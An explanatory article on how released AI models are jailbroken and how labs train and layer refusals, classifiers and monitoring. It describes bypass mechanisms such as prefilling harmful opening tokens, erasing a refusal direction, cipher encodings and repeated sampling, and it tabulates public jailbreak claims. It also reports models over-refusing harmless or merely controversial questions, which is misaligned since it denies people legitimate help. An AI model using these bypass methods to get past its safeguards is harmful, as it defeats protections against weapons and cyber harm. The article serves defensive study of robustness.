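# How released AI models are jailbroken, and why labs delay releases to prepare for it

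## What are refusal training and jailbreaks?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Developers build that ability by training the program on an enormous body of writing, which includes information that companies don't want to give to every customer, such as how poisons act or how intruders get into computer networks. Companies therefore train their models to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. "Safeguards" here means both the refusal training and the filters, monitoring and account rules that the company puts around the model.

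### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to address this in GPT-3. First, the company hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and used about 13,000 requests with such answers to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of texts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the first model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the model was trained to produce answers that scored well. The ranking and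 scoring steps are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning on example answers is now standard in many training pipelines, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

This procedure teaches a model whatever the raters reward, which is not always what the developer intended. If the example answers decline to explain bomb-making, and the raters prefer answers that decline, the model learns to decline. The same procedure could teach it to answer in rhyme. Crowdworkers who rated the answers of an earlier Anthropic assistant had rewarded evasion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that this assistant often refused questions that were merely controversial, and that one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

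To fix this, the researchers had a model judge harm instead of crowdworkers, using a list of about ten written principles. In the first phase, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced the human rankings used in the older method, although people still ranked answers for helpfulness. The resulting assistant refused harmful requests but explained why.

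Both methods use the written rules only to produce training labels. The model never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) named this as one cause of bad refusals; another was that models had to reply at once, without working through doubtful cases. Deliberative alignment uses the long chain of reasoning that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models write before they answer. The researchers gave a model the relevant safety policy with each request and collected its reasoning and answers. They then deleted the policy from the requests and fine-tuned on what was left, so that the finished model can recall and apply the policy without being shown it. After that they used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that could read the policy. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o both at refusing known jailbreak prompts and at answering harmless questions.

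### From refusals to safe completions

The model still had to choose between complying and refusing, and its choice depended on what the user appeared to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a slight change in wording could reverse that choice. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical figures about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, in two slightly different wordings. The model fully answered the drier version and gave the more suspicious-sounding one a one-line refusal. Such a question is dual-use, meaning that the same information can serve a harmless or harmful purpose. OpenAI's public summary of the paper explains that the person asking might be planning a July 4th display, a school project or a bomb.

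Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, mostly sets aside the user's apparent intent and grades what the model writes. During reinforcement learning each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

For example, using invented numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, and gets no reward. A bare apology with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets very little. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the working details and suggests a licensed professional might score *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1, and gets the highest reward of the three. The model learns to answer directly when the request is harmless, to stay high-level when detail would be dangerous, and to refuse with reasons and alternatives when even a high-level answer would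 be unsafe. It still refuses a user who announces an intention to hurt someone.

The evidence for safe-completion training comes from OpenAI, and it is stronger on helpfulness than on safety. In the cleanest comparison, between two models that differed only in their safety training, outside reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by a wider margin in OpenAI's automated grading, 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on openly malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. The most important result for jailbreaks is that GPT-5's unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous than o3's. When Yuan and colleagues tested both models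 on 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7% of o3's.

This approach is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure for disallowed content, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research into answers that explain and redirect. This is still refusal training in the broad sense, since it teaches a model to withhold what its developer has ruled out. But testers can no longer simply count refusals, because someone has to judge whether a polite, partial answer would help anyone do harm.

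### The model and what surrounds it

Refusal training changes the model itself, while the other safeguards operate outside it. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check conversations and can block responses. Software and staff look through past conversations for misuse, and labs can close accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's defences as layers of this sort, and Anthropic lists much the same ones for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

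OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how the layers divide the work. To get hazardous biological information, a user had to get past the model's own training, then a classifier that picked out conversations about biology, then a second classifier that decided whether the user could see the answer, all while risking a ban. On a deliberately hard set of prompts from biology specialists, the training alone produced an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time, leaving the outer layers to handle the other 7.9%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found several jailbreaks that defeated GPT-5's trained refusals, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was patching it when the card came out. All of these could accurately be reported as jailbreaks of GPT-5, but only this one put the whole system in doubt.

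According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and released Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a short list of trusted users. However, a model's trained refusals and the safeguards outside it are not always fully separate. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals and switches it on for accounts that it judges to be higher-risk, so a system outside the model decides which set of refusals applies.

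Public reports often blur the distinction between a model's refusals and the separate classifiers that guard it. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a person known for jailbreaks, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the posts showed a user coaxing the model past its conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all such models, and that this left the classifiers in force. Anthropic added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. On the main point, the two sides were partly talking about different things. A user can get past a model's refusals while its classifiers still work, and a screenshot of an answer does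 not establish which safeguards the answer had to get past.

### What counts as a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic define "jailbreak" somewhat differently. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses the word for prompts that get around refusal training, and its basic jailbreak tests attack the model with the production safeguards switched off. Anthropic uses it for techniques that bypass any of a model's safeguards. During the dispute over Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must also give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But by the end of that month, the company was writing about "minor" jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. The broad definition, which covers bypassing any safeguard, is more useful, provided that whoever reports a jailbreak says which safeguard failed and what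 the model produced.

A jailbreaker uses the model as any customer does. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is a different kind of attack. A thief who copies them has the model permanently, without the classifiers or the account rules. OpenAI addresses this risk with access controls and hardened infrastructure, and takes extra care over "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals. Breaking into a company's servers also differs from jailbreaking, because the intruder may take customer records or internal messages without changing what the model will say.

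Extracting a system prompt is the act most often mistaken for a jailbreak. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and users regularly get models to recite it. This reveals some text but does not in itself unlock any dangerous ability. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and counts their extraction as out of scope, so the alleged Fable 5 prompt that Pliny released alongside the screenshots did not strengthen the claim of a jailbreak. OpenAI tests whether users can extract secrets from a system prompt, but reports the results separately from its jailbreak tests. It also treats prompt injection as a separate category, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them while working for an innocent user.

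### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak is a technique that unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. If a cookery company's chatbot must never discuss desserts, for example, a narrow jailbreak might be an odd wording that gets it to give the baking time for a lemon tart but fails for questions about sponge cake, or even about the tart's filling. A universal jailbreak works unchanged across a wide range of forbidden requests. For the same chatbot, it might be an opening paragraph that, placed before any question, gets the chatbot to explain any dessert. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks that also leave the model's abilities largely intact, so that its answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

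Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI expected that anyone using GPT-5 to work towards a biological weapon would have to keep asking it questions for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields a single answer would not be enough. It therefore focused its defensive work on universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if the one thing it unlocks is harmful enough. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in 2026, grades breadth by degrees, but graders can raise a rating because of a single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

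### Three ways a model reaches the public

Most people use AI models through a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change nearly everything after release. It can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, add a classifier, ban a user or withdraw the service. Anthropic took two of these steps with Fable 5 within three weeks. It suspended access for all users on June 12, 2026, after a US government order, and before restoring access it trained a new classifier against a bypass that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique over 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding.

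Other companies reach the same models through a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The model still runs under the developer's control, so a new classifier can protect these customers too. But the developer can't see as clearly who is asking, because a customer may have thousands of users of its own. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a field in which customers can give each end user a separate identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off a whole business. It reserved the right to revoke access from customers who decline to use the field. Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no record of the model's output. OpenAI screens this output for dangerous biology and chemistry as the model produces it, but cannot review it later. Protection can also vary from one interface to another. Astra has a monitor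 that checks for actions the user never authorised. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may pause a task so the user can review it, while in the API it stops the task.

The third route is to publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Whoever runs a copy of such an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and, as a later section explains, cheaply remove the trained refusals. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer cannot patch weaknesses found after release, because it no longer hosts the model. The developer can release an improved version, but it cannot change or recall the copies people already have, so jailbreaks that work on those copies will keep working.

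## Why can trained refusals be bypassed?

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. It makes the model less likely to reveal that knowledge, but how much less likely depends on how someone asks. Most research into why refusals can be bypassed starts from two causes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023): the aim of refusing competes with the model's other aims, and safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training does.

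### Two ways safety training falls short

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues called conflicts between these aims "competing objectives". Such conflicts are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for a request that causes one. The model can then refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or by writing something very unlikely at that point in the text. Training also discouraged the model from doing either, and sometimes this outweighs its training to refuse. Making the model bigger does not help, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. For example, the method OpenAI used on GPT-3 also penalises the model for drifting too far from the text predictor it started as.

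The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training does. A model learns rare languages, ciphers and odd file formats from the enormous range of text in its general training. Safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary requests in ordinary prose. The model may therefore understand and answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

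To test the idea, the researchers tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming (attacks a developer arranges to find weaknesses). When the researchers made the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one attack worked on each model. In a further set of 317 requests, at least one attack worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. To check the explanation itself, the researchers kept the format of one attack but reversed the instructions that set up the conflict, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

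Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the set, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked. The strongest attacks combined several simple ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combined techniques that a model could resist one at a time, and reported that the results supported mismatched generalisation. The two-part account remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called it prominent but described the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood".

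Wei and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from some encoded requests only because it could not read them, whereas GPT-4 could read them and sometimes answered. Safety training has to cover each new encoding a model can read, and they expected later models to read more of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found the pattern they predicted across several generations of Claude. Complicated ciphers badly impaired the weaker models' work, and the impairment shrank as the models improved.

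Safe-completion training reduces the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because a helpful but dangerous answer earns no reward. But the model is rewarded only on requests that come up in training, so it may still respond dangerously to requests unlike them.

### Refusals a few words deep

Each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes depends on the text so far, so the opening words of a response strongly influence the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training had changed little besides those opening words.

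Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and it began with one of two stock apologies 96.1% of the time. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with a brief apology and refusal, the rate dropped to 2.1%, because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The two versions' probabilities for each successive token of a harmful answer differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

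A little algebra shows how training can end up here. Call the first token of a harmful answer *h*₁ and everything after it *h*₂. Then

P(harmful answer) = P(*h*₁) × P(*h*₂ given *h*₁)

Training can bring the probability of a full harmful answer close to zero by making the model unlikely to begin one, while leaving it just as likely to continue one that has begun. The usual methods don't prevent this. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin by helping with a bomb and then stop to refuse. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model itself writes. Once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a compliant opening.

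As a result, a model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens supplied, it did so 57.0% of the time. To fix this, they trained the model further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the model became slightly less useful in general. The extra training helped less against a different attack, in which a computer searches for text to add to the request. That attack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests.

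Later researchers have tried to make safety behavior last further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models and measured how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at each position up to the 128th token. Total suppression was about three times that of a standard method, and the gain persisted well into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more and more clearly as the answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing. This difference is clearest at the hidden markers that normally open the assistant's turn, so the paper proposes inserting such a marker partway through the answer and checking the model's internal activity there.

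The models in the 2024 work had to start answering immediately, whereas reasoning models first produce a chain of thought, where they can decide whether to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 prompts to four open-weight reasoning models and sampled up to 25 answers to each. When the researchers held the chain of thought fixed, the answers varied much less, so the models were partly deciding whether to refuse while reasoning.

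They then examined prompts where the outcome depended on the reasoning. In a small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether the model refused. It refused in all 15 trials with one opening sentence, but complied in almost all of them with another that meant nearly the same thing. This is much the same weakness as before, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had deliberative alignment training, reached its decision more gradually.

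### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal by subtracting one average from another:

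*r* = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

They did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction *r* from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. When they added *r* instead, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one of Google's Gemma models refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

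Users of ChatGPT or Claude cannot erase the direction themselves, because that requires access to the model's internals. But the same researchers found that adding some strings of text to a request suppresses the direction, so a person who can only type may be able to interfere with the same mechanism.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal was too strong. In the original experiments, with the direction erased, the largest Llama-2 model answered 62.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so the prompt could still make the model refuse. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety and refusals because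 the model lacked an ability, and found that each had its own direction. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it wrongly answer fewer harmful requests and wrongly refuse more harmless ones.

The geometry has held up less well than the practical finding that a small part of a model's activity has a large influence on whether it refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same subtraction to extract a refusal direction from two more open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The influence looks weaker in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues erased the direction from the ones they studied, compliance with harmful requests rose less reliably than it had in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30%. All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, since outsiders cannot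 inspect the activations of closed ones.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A defender has to stop every attempt, while an attacker needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200. If the developer makes the model ten times as resistant, so that *p* is 0.1%, the chance in 200 attempts drops to 18%, but an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts still has about an 86% chance. To keep the overall chance in 200 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about 1 in 20,000.

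Repeating a request can get past a refusal, because models normally choose their words with some randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated harmful requests without changing them and found that one refusal did not rule out a harmful answer later. Repetition can also inflate the measured success rate, because each extra answer gives a careless judge another chance to mislabel gibberish as a success. When any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, every request appeared to succeed eventually. A stricter AI judge put the figure at 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading put it at 42%.

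The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, but in practice some requests are much harder to unlock than others. Suppose half of a set of requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but after 200 attempts the attacker has unlocked only about 49% of the set, nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The formula predicts 87%.

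Experiments show this slowing. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which tried many random variations of each request, found that success rose predictably with the number of attempts *N*, following a power law:

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to each model. If *p* were a single fixed value, the left-hand side would eventually shrink much faster than this. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as unknown and lets it vary. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but also attributes its shape to averaging over unequal chances of success.

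*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Prompt injection is not jailbreaking, but successful attempts can be counted the same way. Of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% succeeded. If people had spread those attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, but the gap is also consistent with the model being weak in some scenarios and much stronger in others.

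*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) also points out that a figure for repeated attempts is meaningful only if the attack or the target varies between tries. Sending the same request repeatedly to a model with no randomness amounts to one attempt. Switching to another company's model doesn't always give the attacker an independent chance either. In the competition, the organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models. The attacks worked 44–81% of the time, depending on the model, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

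An attacker who studies each failure can also raise *p* from one attempt to the next, and a developer who notices the attempts can close the account or block the technique. The formula is useful as a warning about low failure rates, but it poorly predicts any particular attacker's success.

### How many different attempts are there?

Attackers have many ways to vary a request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, catalogues 67 simple techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums. The list has 23 basic ways of presenting a request, 21 optional additions, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into another medium, and 6 kinds of follow-up message. An attacker can include or leave out each of the 21 additions, which alone gives 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. After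 excluding combinations that make no sense and allowing at most one transformation at a time, FAR.AI still counted more than 100 million variants.

Most of these variants are probably useless. FAR.AI found that some techniques made no difference or even lowered the success rate, and it found no broadly effective jailbreak in two of the leading systems it tested. But the count excludes methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which can be especially effective against well-defended systems. Because a developer cannot train against 100 million variants one by one, it has to teach the model something general enough to cover variants that nobody has tried.

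### Do smarter models see through attacks?

More capable models were only slightly more robust to attack in the data Xander Davies (2025) showed in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work at the UK AI Security Institute. Capability, measured by scores on a set of hard science questions called GPQA, accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). Davies recalled people thinking that slightly smarter models would understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. He credited most of the improvement he had seen to companies' deliberate investment in defences.

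The figure comes from a 2025 competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results and notes that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. The 2026 competition had almost the same result. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, equivalent to an R² of about 0.10. With only 13 models, that correlation could easily have been due to chance.

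One reason may be that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions in a model's activity for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while it answers. If so, better understanding would not be enough unless training also connected it to refusal. Greater ability can even make safeguards less effective, as the UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a capable model may converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system cannot follow. Wei and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2023 and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

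Better evidence suggests that newer training can make a model harder to attack. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model was also the most robust: attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. These worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the newer model because the set includes attacks developed against the older one. But the organisers took at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so those attacks make up no more than about 14% of the set, too few to explain the gap of 29 percentage points. The researchers concluded that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its raw capability.

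Extra reasoning also seems to make models harder to jailbreak, though not always. Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning settings generally help because the model has more chance to detect a trick and a monitor has more text to read. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Newer versions of a model aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak either. When FAR.AI combined techniques at random, it found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

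Tests of a finished product rarely show how much of its resistance to jailbreaks comes from the model itself, because the product's classifiers are usually running too. OpenAI's basic jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to measuring the model alone because they leave out the outer safeguards. A later section describes how OpenAI trained Astra for robustness.

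## How soon after release do working bypasses appear, and why so quickly?

Since the middle of 2025, outsiders have usually claimed a jailbreak of a major new model within two days of its release, and several times on the first day. Most of these claims rest on a few forbidden answers that nobody else has checked, but some come from independent testers who found universal jailbreaks.

In July 2025 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4, and the security firm NeuralTrust jailbroke it in two days. A month later the firm jailbroke GPT-5 in 24 hours, according to a SecurityWeek report quoted in Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise* (2025). Two more security firms, Tenable and SPLX, also claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The same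 month, Pliny the Liberator took only hours to get forbidden answers from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's first open-weight models since 2019, and posted them online, according to Gülen's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, claimed to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) on the anonymous website Intelligibberish. Fable 5 came out on June 9. Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards within 48 hours, and by June 12 the US government had a report of a different bypass found by Amazon's researchers. In July the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "within hours", according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Grok 4.5 was also reportedly bypassed within hours of its release.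 Better evidence came at the end of July, when FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had broken both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the table, a dash means that these accounts give no answer.

| Model and release | Time to first public claim | Who made the claim | What they obtained | Outside check | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
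| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2 days | NeuralTrust | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS, August 2025 | Hours | Pliny the Liberator | Instructions for methamphetamine, a Molotov cocktail, VX nerve agent and malware | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail or other explosive device | – | A general statement that it keeps improving its safeguards |
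| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 30 minutes of work, announced after 5 days | AIM Intelligence | Instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus | – | None when the account appeared |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Within 48 hours | Pliny the Liberator | Screenshots on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | None | Disputed that it was a jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Within 3 days | Amazon researchers | Several software flaws, and code exploiting one of them | Anthropic reviewed it with the US government | Called it minor and trained a new classifier |
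| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Hours | UK AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks | The finder is a government tester | – |
| Grok 4.5, 2026 | Reportedly hours; FAR.AI's result came on July 29 | FAR.AI, for the later result | Reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | The finder is an independent nonprofit | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | None widely reported | | | | |
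| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | None widely reported | | | | |

These times don't all measure the same thing. AIM Intelligence's work took 30 minutes, and the company announced it five days after the release. NeuralTrust's 24 hours are counted from the release of GPT-5. It is unclear whether the hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are counted from its release or from the start of the Institute's testing.

The table also overrepresents quick successes, because a firm that breaks a model overnight writes a blog post about it, while someone who tries for a week and fails usually writes nothing. Models have also often been jailbroken before the first public claim. The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5's safeguards before OpenAI published the system card. FAR.AI found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those meant to stop help with weapons of mass destruction, and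 worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risk. It mentioned this in a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), which attracted much less attention than the Molotov cocktail jailbreak.

For similar reasons, the lack of headlines about jailbreaks of Astra and Fable 5.2 is only weak evidence that they are harder to jailbreak. OpenAI gave Astra to enterprise and security partners first, and most paying ChatGPT subscribers could not use it on launch day, as The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) complained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day for a "messy" rollout. A launch like that gives fewer attackers access to the model on day one, and corporate customers have little reason to post jailbreaks on social media.

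### How much does a day-one jailbreak prove?

NeuralTrust and Tenable both got instructions for a Molotov cocktail within a few messages. This is a common test, and readers argued about it under the Slashdot story. Some pointed out that the instructions are all over the internet and that the device is very simple. Others compared the test to the EICAR file, a harmless file used to check whether antivirus software is working. They argued that if the safeguards miss a Molotov cocktail, they might miss something much worse.

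The comparison is flawed because developers defend some subjects far more heavily than others. GPT-5's two extra classifiers screened for dangerous biology, so a request about petrol bombs probably had to get past little more than the model's own training. The security firms gave good reason to think this training could fail within a day, but they did not show that anyone could get help with a biological weapon from the same product, which is what OpenAI built the classifiers to prevent.

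A Molotov recipe also gives an attacker almost nothing new. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a jailbreak that adds no capability beyond existing tools is classed as informational without further grading. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. The scale covers only cyberattacks, but the same reasoning would put a Molotov recipe at or near the bottom.

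Anthropic has a conflict of interest in defining what counts as serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that developers mostly grade jailbreaks of their own products, often by unpublished rules, and look better when the grades are low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs before release, and he and Barton-Cooper report that labs listen to its findings but contest how severe the jailbreaks are. Publishing a scale at least lets outsiders dispute a particular grade, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support this one.

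Some claims in the table concern much worse things than petrol bombs, but nobody has confirmed that the answers were any good. Pliny's screenshots from GPT-OSS covered four quite different subjects, which suggests a fairly broad technique, but a screenshot of instructions for VX does not establish that they would work. A chemist would have to judge that, and there are good reasons not to publish the material a chemist would need. AIM Intelligence's claim about sarin and smallpox would be the most alarming in the table if it were true, but Intelligibberish mentions no outside check. It also blames the weakness on Anthropic's decision to make Opus 4.6 refuse fewer questions about AI safety research (14% instead of about 60%), without giving evidence that this was how AIM Intelligence bypassed the safeguards.

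A single answer, however harmful, also doesn't show that the technique works consistently, as Davies expects of a universal jailbreak. In most day-one posts, the person making the claim has chosen a handful of outputs, possibly from hundreds of attempts.

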